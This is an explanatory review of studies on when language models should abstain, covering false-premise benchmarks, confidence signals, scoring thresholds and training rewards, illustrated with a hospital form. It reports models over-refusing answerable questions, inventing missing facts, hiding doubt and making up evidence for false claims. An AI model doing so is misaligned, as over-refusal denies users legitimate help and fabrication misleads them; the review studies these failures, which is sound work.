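| Wrong level of detail, such as asking for a firm's average salary when the text gives two of fifty | RefusalBench | Not recorded |
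| Answer unknown to anyone | AbstentionBench | Recorded as unknown |
| Stale, because the answer may have changed since training | AbstentionBench | Recorded, but possibly out of date |
| Contradictory text | RefusalBench | None; two recorded values disagree |
| Unclear intent, or ambiguity | Both | None; the item itself needs rewording |
| Subjective question | Both | None |

A single score for "abstention" averages over most of these rows, so a model could do well by recognising famous unsolved problems and still enter a verbal score for every patient with a breathing tube.

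### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 data sets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, and includes answerable ones to show when models abstain too often. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A small Llama model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels in 88% of a sample.

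Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions about things nobody can know, such as future events. It was close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient. These items are purely "not recorded", because the patient had an age, symptoms and test results that the models were not given. The models answered anyway. Larger models were hardly better, and Llama's average barely changed between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

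Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The most surprising result was that abstention was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. It also fell on mathematics, where the same training had made one of the models more accurate on answerable problems. Giving this model more room to reason raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

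The reasoning models often invented the missing details of a problem and then solved it. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but left it out of the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers. That is plausible, since training can't reward a model for recognizing that a question has no answer unless someone deliberately includes such questions.

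### Newer reasoning models

The two reasoning models in that comparison date from early 2025. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested newer ones in December 2025 on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five queries. From mildest to strongest, these were a neutral question about whether the claim is true, a question that hints that it is, a question that takes it for granted, a request for an article supporting it, and a demand for such an article with citations.

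A language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. For a false claim, only disagreement counted as correct. The table gives the share of correct replies, averaged over the five versions of each query.

| Model | False claims, without reasoning | False claims, with reasoning | True claims, without reasoning | True claims, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
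| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

With reasoning switched on, every model challenged more false claims but still left 26% to 42% of them unchallenged on average, depending on the model. These averages include the neutral queries, which presuppose nothing. On the most demanding version, the reasoning models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged. Part of the two Qwen models' improvement came from disagreeing more often in general, since they also confirmed fewer true claims.

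This seems to contradict *AbstentionBench* because the two studies reward different behaviour. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning made the models more decisive, with fewer neutral replies. That helps when a premise is false and the model knows enough to say so, but hurts when the correct reply is that nobody can tell. On partly true claims, where a neutral reply was correct, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell from 25.7% to 7.9% with reasoning. In a decision aid, reasoning may therefore help with items that do not apply but do harm with items that nobody recorded, and an average over both would hide this.

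Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 cases in which two of the models had supported a false claim. The model expressed uncertainty while reasoning in 57% of them. It presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts in 43%, and it made up evidence in about 12%, nearly always when the user wanted an article.

Patients' questions often carry premises of this kind. Cancer-Myth, a benchmark that Wang Bill Zhu and others published in 2025, has 585 doctor-checked questions about cancer that contain false presuppositions. In the first results, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each corrected no more than 30% of them. The researchers deliberately looked for questions that models get wrong, so this is not the failure rate for ordinary patients' questions, and all three models are now old. Still, failing to correct a false premise can do harm. If a mother asks how long her children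 should stay away so that they don't catch her cancer, a reply of "two weeks" would separate the family for no reason and confirm her mistaken fear that they could catch it.

### Why confidence does not reveal a false premise

A common way to make a model abstain is to measure its confidence in its answer and withhold the answer when confidence is low. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, by Benedikt Wagner, tests whether this method catches false premises. It evaluates five fairly small models (2 to 14 billion parameters) on 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE.

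Wagner measured confidence mainly as the average log-probability of the pieces of text that make up the answer:

confidence = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(piece *i*, given the question and the earlier pieces)

If the model gave the two pieces of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the average log-probability is (−0.105 − 0.223)/2 = −0.164, or a typical probability of about 0.85 per piece. A second measure was how widely the model spread its probability over possible first pieces. Wagner then trained a simple classifier to use both measures to predict whether the premise was false.

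| Signal | AUROC for false premises, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Classifier trained on both confidence measures | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model afterwards whether its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the question has a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words in the question | 0.59 |
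| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.73 |

Confidence was little or no better than guessing because every probability in the formula takes the question as given. The result therefore measures how predictable the answer is once someone has asked the question, not whether the question should have been asked. A smooth explanation of why people use only 10% of their brains can be highly predictable, because the myth and explanations of it are common. Similarly, a model that has seen many coma charts with a 1 for patients on breathing tubes could predict another 1 with great confidence.

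Low confidence also has a different meaning. SelfAware's questions have short answers that a program can check. Wagner split the questions into three groups and compared the groups' average scores. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, in standard deviations from the mean.

| | Answerable, model right | Answerable, model wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
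| Internal signal of answerability | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from the rest, but it is about the same for a wrong answer as for an answer to an impossible question. No cutoff on the first row could tell an aid which of the two it had, although one calls for a better source and the other for "not applicable". The second row has the opposite strength. It separates questions with an answer from questions without one, and says almost nothing about whether the model got the answer right. (Its values are flattering, since much of the difference between SelfAware's two kinds of question lies in their words.)

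A model's confidence can help detect some false premises. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about invented countries, its confidence separated them from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, probably because the unfamiliar names lowered its confidence. The questions on a hospital form lack this cue, because a phrase like "best verbal response" is ordinary whether or not the patient has a breathing tube.

The internal signal on CREPE is better than confidence but still modest. It is mainly evidence that the models contain some information about false premises that doesn't appear in their answers. Larger models may also be better at judging a premise when asked to, but these experiments are not enough to establish that.

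### Telling a model to check the premise

Telling a model to point out false premises can lead it to challenge sound ones too. Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B another 240 questions from the CREPE sample, half of them with false premises. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When Wagner added an instruction to briefly point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. In one reply to a sound question, it said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen 2.5 7B did no better than chance, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones.

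The instruction had made the models challenge more questions without improving their ability to tell false premises from true ones. Wagner therefore used the internal signal to choose which questions to add the instruction to. For Llama, this cut false challenges to 14%, but the model then caught only 42% of the false premises.

What these rates mean in use depends on how common false premises are. Suppose 250 of 1,000 questions have one, as in CREPE.

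| Treatment | False premises challenged (of 250) | Sound questions challenged (of 750) | Share of challenges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction on every question | 185 | 428 | 30% |
| Instruction only where the internal signal is low | 105 | 105 | 50% |

The paper says precision tripled, but these rates don't support an increase that large. If false premises were rarer, as inapplicable items are on many forms, most challenges would be mistaken even with the signal.

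A model can also challenge a false premise but correct it wrongly. Wagner compared the objections with CREPE's own corrections, using software that checks whether one statement follows from another. Llama explicitly challenged 74% of the false premises, but only 39% received a challenge that also passed this check. Some of the challenges that failed were probably good corrections in unexpected words, while others replaced one false claim with another.

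Wagner also required that a model answer no more than 15% of false-premise questions. When the internal signal was used to decide which questions to answer, four of the five models met this limit with the required statistical confidence, but they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the final test. A decision aid that left three-quarters of its applicable fields blank would avoid this error but be of little use.

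Prompting worked better for Kirichenko and colleagues, whose prompt described several situations that call for abstention and raised recall without much loss of precision. The difference may come from the questions, since a mathematics problem with its numbers deleted is easy to tell from an intact one, while a sound Reddit question and a flawed one can look alike.

### Controlled edits

*RefusalBench* comes closest to the work of a decision aid, because the model must answer from a supplied text alone. Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions about single passages, all of which the leading models in their test could answer. They had several language models make edits in six categories and kept only the edits that all of those models approved. This produced 1,600 test questions, and a person who checked a sample accepted 93.1% of it. A second set has 1,506 questions that each use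 several documents.

In one kind of edit, "Stopped vs. Never Started", the question is why John stopped attending meetings, when the text says he never attended any. The right response is a code for a false premise. Other edits involve questions about where a living person is buried, or why a boom caused a new law when the text says the law caused the boom. In another, the question is how many Model Z cars a firm sold, when the text says the firm never released the car. In Kaplan's terms, this question presumes a release without presupposing one, so "None" would be true, but the benchmark counts only the false-premise code as right.

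Each category also includes mild edits that leave the question answerable, to detect over-abstention. One asks for the chief executive of "InnoTech, the Google subsidiary". The firm has no connection to Google, but the text names its chief executive, and the expected response is that name. This fits Strawson's later view that a false detail need not make a question about something else unanswerable, though a careful reply would also correct the detail.

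Claude Sonnet 4 did best on single passages, giving the correct refusal code 73.0% of the time when a refusal was due. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Both models date from 2025. Extra reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4's rate by less than one percentage point.

Muhamed and colleagues distinguish refusing when appropriate from giving the right reason for refusing. On single passages, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable ones. When it refused correctly, it often gave the wrong reason.

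The most common wrong reason was "missing information". The models gave it in 25% of all their responses on single passages, although it was correct for only about one question in nine. They made this error most often on ambiguous questions and those at the wrong level of detail. A model that made the same error on a hospital form would mark inapplicable items as "not recorded", and a nurse would go looking for values that do not exist.

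The instructions for the multi-document test define a false premise as one that the documents contradict or do not support. Designers of decision aids should avoid copying this definition, because it counts unrecorded facts as false. If a note never mentions a breathing tube and someone asks when the patient's tube went in, a model that follows the instructions will call the premise false, even though the note doesn't show that she had no tube. The correct entry is that nobody recorded whether she had one. The instructions also rank "false premise" above "missing information" whenever both could fit, which makes this mistake more likely.

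Muhamed and colleagues conclude that developers can train selective refusal. Their main evidence comes from OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Versions trained on pairs of better and worse replies chose the right refusal more often than earlier versions trained only to imitate sample replies, and 3.4 times as often at 7 billion parameters. The later versions were still right only 5.1% to 19.3% of the time. The comparison shows that training affects the ability, but not how far training aimed at refusal could improve it.

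### Confident answers to nonsense

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, goes beyond false premises to questions that make no sense. The project's own page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, lists 100 questions in version 2, with 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions combine real technical terms in meaningless ways. One is about the "fiduciary intensity" of the paragraphs in a board resolution, which is not something lawyers measure.

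Three language models grade every reply as green if it clearly rejects the premise, amber if it raises a problem but still goes along with the question, and red if it treats the nonsense as valid. In early 2026, Arena, which runs public comparisons of AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of green replies ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Model | Green replies |
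|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 chat | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Claude models improved quickly, from 43% with Opus 4.1 to 91% with Sonnet 4.6, but Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.5 chat gave another 39 amber replies, so it accepted the nonsense outright in 27 cases. DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than Qwen 3.5 but scored much lower, so size does not explain the differences in scores, which Arena attributes to training choices.

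All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. Wagner's results show that models can object to sound questions as well as flawed ones. The scores would be more informative alongside the same models' results on 100 strange but sensible questions.

The flaw in these questions also differs from the one in a medical form. A model can reject a question about "fiduciary intensity" without knowing anything about the case, because the term applies to no resolution. A verbal score applies to most patients, but her tube makes it inapplicable to this one. A model could be excellent at spotting nonsense and still not connect a tube mentioned on page two of the notes with a box on page four.

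### Refuse, correct or repair

Researchers disagree about whether a model that notices a false premise should refuse to answer, correct the premise and stop, or correct it and answer the question the person should have asked. The last option is appealing because it can address the worry behind the question. For example, a good doctor would tell the mother who fears that her children will catch her cancer that it does not spread by contact, and might add that visitors with a cold should stay away while chemotherapy weakens her immune system.

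The grading rules conflict. The next table applies them to a made-up question about how many days have passed since a bank last called Ana, whom it has never called. Where a rule does not determine the grade, the table gives the most likely one.

| Reply | AbstentionBench | RefusalBench | Sathyanathan and colleagues | BullshitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Pass | Fail; wrong reason or none | Fail; neutral | Probably not green |
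| "The bank has never called her." | Pass | Pass, with the right code | Pass | Green |
| "The bank has never called her. It emailed her 12 days ago." | Pass | Probably fail; counts as an answer | Pass | Green or amber |
| "I see no call, but counting from the day she joined, 412 days." | Probably pass | Fail | Probably fail | Amber or red |
| "412 days." | Fail | Fail | Fail | Red |

*AbstentionBench* is the most lenient. It instructs the judge to accept either a bare refusal or a correction followed by an answer to the corrected question. *RefusalBench* is the strictest about form, since its multi-document test requires the model to reply with only a code. Only a reply that corrects the premise and then stops does well under every rule.

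The fourth reply, which notices the flaw and helps anyway, is the most disputed. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a pseudonymous blog, objects that BullshitBench can give such a reply the same grade as one that misses the flaw. In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then offered a way to define and score it, and all three judges graded the reply red.

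A keyword search in the critique found phrases such as "not a real concept" in 194 of 3,242 red replies, or 6%. Such a search misses some cases and miscounts others, but the figure suggests that most red replies did miss the flaw. Moving all 194 up to amber would raise each company's average by at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2, so this objection hardly affects the ranking.

Grading has a larger effect on the apparent harm from reasoning. Arena reports that reasoning made several families of models worse at rejecting nonsense. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of settings and found that more reasoning lowered the score in 11, raised it in eight and made no clear difference in six. More reasoning tended to make Claude's replies shorter and other models' replies longer. Judges are told to assess whether the answer outweighs the objection, so a long, helpful reply can lose marks even if it includes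 the objection. Some of the decline may therefore come from how the models wrote rather than from a failure to notice the nonsense.

The critique concedes the best argument for the strict rule, that the user's beliefs matter more than the model's. If a reply mentions in passing that a treatment does not exist and then explains how to take it, the patient may well overlook the correction and try to take it.

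Whether an aid should stop after correcting a false premise or go on to answer a repaired question should depend on who or what reads the reply. A person in conversation can usually take in both a correction and a useful answer, provided the correction comes first and the answer clearly belongs to a different question. The mother, for example, benefits from hearing about colds. When the reply goes into a form, software may keep the value and drop the explanation, just as a program can drop the T from a coma score of 10T. If an aid writes "never called; emailed 12 days ago" in the field for days since the last call, the next program may store 12. The aid should enter "not applicable" with the reason, and put the date of the email in a separate field.

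## Training experiments on when not to answer

Many of the models in these benchmarks answered questions that had no answer. One likely reason is that the tests that developers use to train and compare models give more credit for a guess than for "I don't know". Changing the reward can make a model abstain more often, but it is harder to make it abstain on the right questions or distinguish an item that does not apply from one whose value is unknown.

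### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away *L* points for an error. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

When *L* = 0, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess, because even a 1% chance of a point is better than none. When *L* = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. If it answers when it is 60% sure, it loses 0.6 points on average.

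Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading sets *L* to 0 and so rewards guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On such tests, a model that admits when it is unsure will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. They therefore doubt that a few extra tests for invented facts will help. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions of the main tests, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for errors, which is the same rule solved for *L*. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

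"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes some errors to facts that follow no learnable pattern, such as birthdays, rather than to grading. The paper argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only on that text can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those birthdays, but grading discourages abstaining.

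*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that this account names two causes, the model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but does not separate them in an experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind of question, but an honest reply would differ between them.

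### Stating the threshold

A second objection is that models may ignore the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on trivia questions with 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A model that follows the threshold should abstain more, or at least no less, when the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, but average abstention fell from 24% to 19%.

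The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. At a threshold of 75%, abstention rose from 20% to 91% when Moon added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. When Moon told the models never to abstain, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so at 91% abstention they were skipping many questions they could have answered correctly.

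Larger models follow a threshold more closely, but still only partly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B gave its own confidence too little weight, so one extra point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues later ran a case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by never answering.

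Moon also tried to train a model, OLMo 3 7B, to apply the threshold. The training set had 2,276 trivia questions, each with an estimate of how likely the model's answer was to be right. Moon trained the model to give its answer if the estimate was above the stated threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. The training used thresholds of 50% and 90%, and the test added three others.

| Stated threshold | Used in training | Questions answered |
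|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 17% |
| 50% | Yes | 31% |
| 60% | No | 4% |
| 75% | No | 1% |
| 90% | Yes | 0% |

A model that followed the rule would answer more questions at a 30% threshold than at 50%. This one did not, and it also abstained far too often. At 75%, it withheld about 19 in 20 of the correct answers whose estimates were above the threshold.

A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. The original two-threshold training also worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, that model scored worse at 75% than it would have by always abstaining, and after training it scored better. Moon ran each experiment only once, but the results suggest that the first failure came partly from the particular model and training data.

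### Sure of an answer that does not exist

Even a model that followed the threshold perfectly could still fill in items that do not apply. The usual examples in this debate are questions that have an answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation, all wrong. The dissertation has a title, so "I don't know" would have been a good reply. *I-CALM* (2026) also studies questions that have an answer, and separates them from questions where the correct response is to withhold one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete.

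Suppose a model is trained on coma charts in which 95% of patients with breathing tubes have a verbal score of 1. It will assign a probability of about 95% to 1 being the expected entry for the next such patient, which is enough to pass a threshold of 75% or 90%. The penalty for an error would have to be at least 19 points for the model to leave that score blank. The model would then also have to leave blank every applicable item on which its confidence was below 95%.

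If the hospital uses its old charts as the answer key, training will reinforce the mistake. With *L* = 3, entering 1 for an intubated patient earns the model 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

The threshold arithmetic is sound, but no grade is correct for this patient, so the true chance of being right is 0%. The model's 95% rests on the assumption that the question has an answer, as do the confidence scores in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*.

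### A two-step rule

The solution is to estimate two probabilities:

- *a* is the chance that the item applies to this case.
- *q* is the chance that the model's best value is right, if the item applies.

The model can enter a value, write "not applicable" or abstain. Suppose a correct value or a correct "not applicable" earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and any wrong entry costs *L*. A value is right only if the item applies and the model has the right value for it, which has probability *a* × *q*. "Not applicable" is right with probability 1 − *a*. Each entry is worth making only if its probability exceeds the same threshold as before, which gives this procedure:

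1. If 1 − *a* > *L*/(1 + *L*), write "not applicable".
2. Otherwise, if *a* × *q* > *L*/(1 + *L*), enter the value.
3. Otherwise, abstain and report whether the doubt is about *a* or *q*.

The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most one entry can pass when *L* is at least 1. The next table applies the rule to the verbal item with *L* = 3, which gives a threshold of 0.75. The probabilities are made up.

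| Case | *a* | *q* | Chance a value is right | Chance "not applicable" is right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tube; the notes quote what she said | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 | Enter the grade |
| The notes record a tube | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | "Not applicable" |
| No tube; the notes barely mention her speech | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.02 | Abstain; test her speech |
| Silent patient; nobody recorded whether there was a tube | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.50 | Abstain; check for a tube |

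In the second row, the model's confidence in the grade makes no difference, because *a* × *q* cannot exceed *a*. Entering 1 would lose 2.9 points on average, while entering "not applicable" would gain 0.9.

The last two rows show why a single confidence score is not enough even when abstaining is the right decision. A value is almost equally likely to be right in both cases, but in one a nurse should test the patient's speech, and in the other someone should find out whether she has a tube.

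The penalties need not be equal. A false "not applicable" could hide slurred speech in a patient who is having a stroke. If a hospital set the penalty for that mistake at 9 points, the aid would have to be more than 90% sure that the item did not apply before answering "not applicable".

The rule requires a good estimate of *a*. A skip rule can supply the estimate without training when the record contains the deciding fact. If the fact is in free text, the model has to find it and infer what it means for the item.

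### Early training on unanswerable questions

Researchers have trained models on unanswerable questions for years. SQuAD 2.0, which Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang published in 2018, contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. It added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to about 100,000 answerable ones. Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions to resemble the others, so a program could not succeed just by picking out a phrase of the right type. It had to predict "no answer" when the paragraph did not support one.

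The label "no answer" covers both kinds of gap. Suppose a paragraph says that a bridge opened in 1932 and is still in use. "Who designed the bridge?" has an answer that the paragraph leaves out, while "When did the bridge collapse?" has none. Both questions get the same label, so a model can get full marks without learning the difference.

R-Tuning, a method that Hanning Zhang and others published in 2024, deals with the limits of a model's own knowledge. Researchers test the model on questions with known answers, then train it to add that it is sure when its reply was right and unsure when its reply was wrong.

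The labels in R-Tuning depend on what the model knows, so a stronger model would have more answers labeled "sure". But whether an item applies depends on the patient and is the same for every model. If the answer key gives patients with breathing tubes a verbal score of 1 and the model gives the same score, R-Tuning would train the model to add that it is sure.

The answer key can also cause the opposite error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer may be marked wrong only because the key omits it. Training on that label would teach a model to treat a correct answer as uncertain.

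### The cost of reinforcement training

In reinforcement training, a model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes the kinds of reply that earn rewards more likely. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for the right result and 0 for anything else. This is the case where *L* = 0, so a model should learn never to abstain.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement finetuning to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. With every problem, they told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards.

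In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The researchers deleted the words that said where the numbers started, which made many answers possible. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

To counter this, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems unanswerable by deleting a key fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something not in the problem, or removing the question. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these and gave a reward of 1 for replying "I don't know" to them. The table compares models after ordinary training and after training with the 10% mix.

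| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | School problems correct | Competition problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

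The three larger models changed substantially, but the smallest learned to refuse only once about 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy mostly fell only slightly, but the drop reached 10 points on the competition problems, a set of only 40. The drop also grew with the share of unanswerable training problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was about 45%, compared with 55% when there were none.

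Some of this drawback follows from the reward itself. Let *u* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and *p* the chance that the model would solve it if it is answerable. Refusing earns *u* on average, and answering earns (1 − *u*) × *p*. With the 10% mix, *u* is 0.1 for a model that cannot distinguish flawed problems from sound ones, so refusing earns more whenever *p* is below about 11%. The reward therefore encourages the model to say "I don't know" to hard but sound problems as well as to flawed ones.

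The labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's changes and found that about 87% had made the problem unanswerable as intended. If the sample was typical, roughly one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems was either answerable or broken in some trivial way, and training still rewarded the model for refusing it.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

Reasoning models often notice that a question is missing information but keep reasoning anyway. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models had identified what was missing within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, but still wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The researchers also tested people, and the 83 who passed an attention check took about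 equally long on both kinds of question.

The researchers designed a reward for models that stop soon after noticing the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

*n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first one that another language model judges to mention missing information. If no sentence mentions it, the last term is 0. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in its tenth sentence, writes 30 more and then correctly abstains. Its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it stops after the twelfth sentence instead, its reward is about 0.92.

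Researchers trained four reasoning models, three with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. After training, the models' abstention rate on unanswerable test questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and their reasoning became 44% shorter.

Two simpler rewards also improved abstention. One depended only on whether the response was correct, and the other also penalized length. The next table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter models on questions from *AbstentionBench*. The researchers put questions with false premises and subjective questions in one group.

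| | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and length penalty | Stopping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on false-premise and subjective questions | 46% | 73% | 73% | 61% |
| Abstained on other unanswerable questions | 69% | 85% | 84% | 77% |
| Correct on answerable questions from the false-premise and subjective sets | 64% | 56% | 57% | 66% |
| Correct on other answerable questions | 72% | 69% | 64% | 72% |

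In these results, the stopping reward raised abstention less than the simpler rewards did, but it better preserved the models' ability to answer answerable questions correctly. Training on unanswerable questions and rewarding abstention on them probably caused most of the increase in abstention.

On a form with few inapplicable items, the stopping reward would still be the better choice. If 50 of 1,000 items did not apply and the rates in the first and third rows of the table held, a model trained with the correctness-only reward would catch 6 more inapplicable items than one trained with the stopping reward, but it would give 95 fewer correct answers.

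Over-abstention remained common. On 1,000 other questions, one of the models trained with the stopping reward abstained on 18.4% of those it should have answered. The same model without this training, but with a detector that cut its reasoning short, abstained on 33.3%. At a rate of 18.4%, a form with 20 applicable items would have three or four wrongly left blank.

The stopping reward is also better suited to missing information than to false premises. The judge looks for sentences that say something is unknown or not given, so it could easily miss "The bank has never called this customer", which states a known fact. The model would then get no extra reward for stopping there.

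### Working back to the question

Another approach leaves the model as it is and checks its reasoning afterwards. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, suggest that a model that should have abstained has often answered a different question from the one the user asked. Their method, trace inversion, has three steps:

1. The model reasons through the question and answers it.
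2. The model receives only the reasoning and reconstructs the question it seems to answer.
3. Three checks compare the reconstructed question with the original. One measures how similar the sentences are, one asks the language model whether the two questions mean the same, and one uses a separate model to check whether the new question has support in the original. If at least two find a mismatch, the system abstains.

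Suppose a clerk asks how many days have passed since the bank last called Ana, whom it has never called. The model counts from the day she became a customer and answers 412. The question reconstructed from that reasoning would probably be how long Ana has been a customer, and comparing it with the clerk's question would reveal the error.

The researchers tested trace inversion on four models and nine sets of questions, against five other ways of deciding when to abstain. They counted a decision as correct if the system answered when the model's answer was right and abstained when it was wrong. Trace inversion did best in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set, by 8.7 percentage points on average. Overall, it made the correct decision about 73% of the time, but this figure does not show how many of the errors were abstentions when the model's answer was right.

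Six of the nine sets contained only questions with answers. On the three that also contained unanswerable questions, the other methods did on average 14 to 20 points worse than on comparable answerable sets, while trace inversion did 3 to 7 points worse. This is encouraging, but none of the nine sets consisted of false-premise questions.

The method misses false premises that the model accepts completely. If the model invents a call and reasons that it took place 412 days ago, the reconstructed question will be the one the clerk asked, so all three checks will find a match and the system will release the answer. The same would happen with a coma chart if the model reasoned that the patient made no sound and therefore scores 1.

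Trace inversion could still be a useful second check when a model tends to replace an inapplicable item with a similar one that applies. It needs three language model requests per question, which could be expensive for a long form. It also produces only a decision to abstain, so the reason for abstaining has to come from another method.

### Rewarding the right reason

Shi and colleagues counted "I don't know" as the correct reply to every unanswerable problem, whether a fact was missing or a condition was impossible. Tsvilodub and colleagues accepted any form of abstention. Training with either reward does not encourage a model to distinguish "not applicable" from "not recorded".

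*Abstain-R1* (2026), by Haotian Zhai, Jingcheng Liang and Dongyeop Kang, uses reinforcement training to reward both abstention and the clarification that follows it. Results from *RefusalBench* suggest that training can also improve a model's choice of reason for refusing, since later versions of OLMo 2 picked the right refusal code more often.

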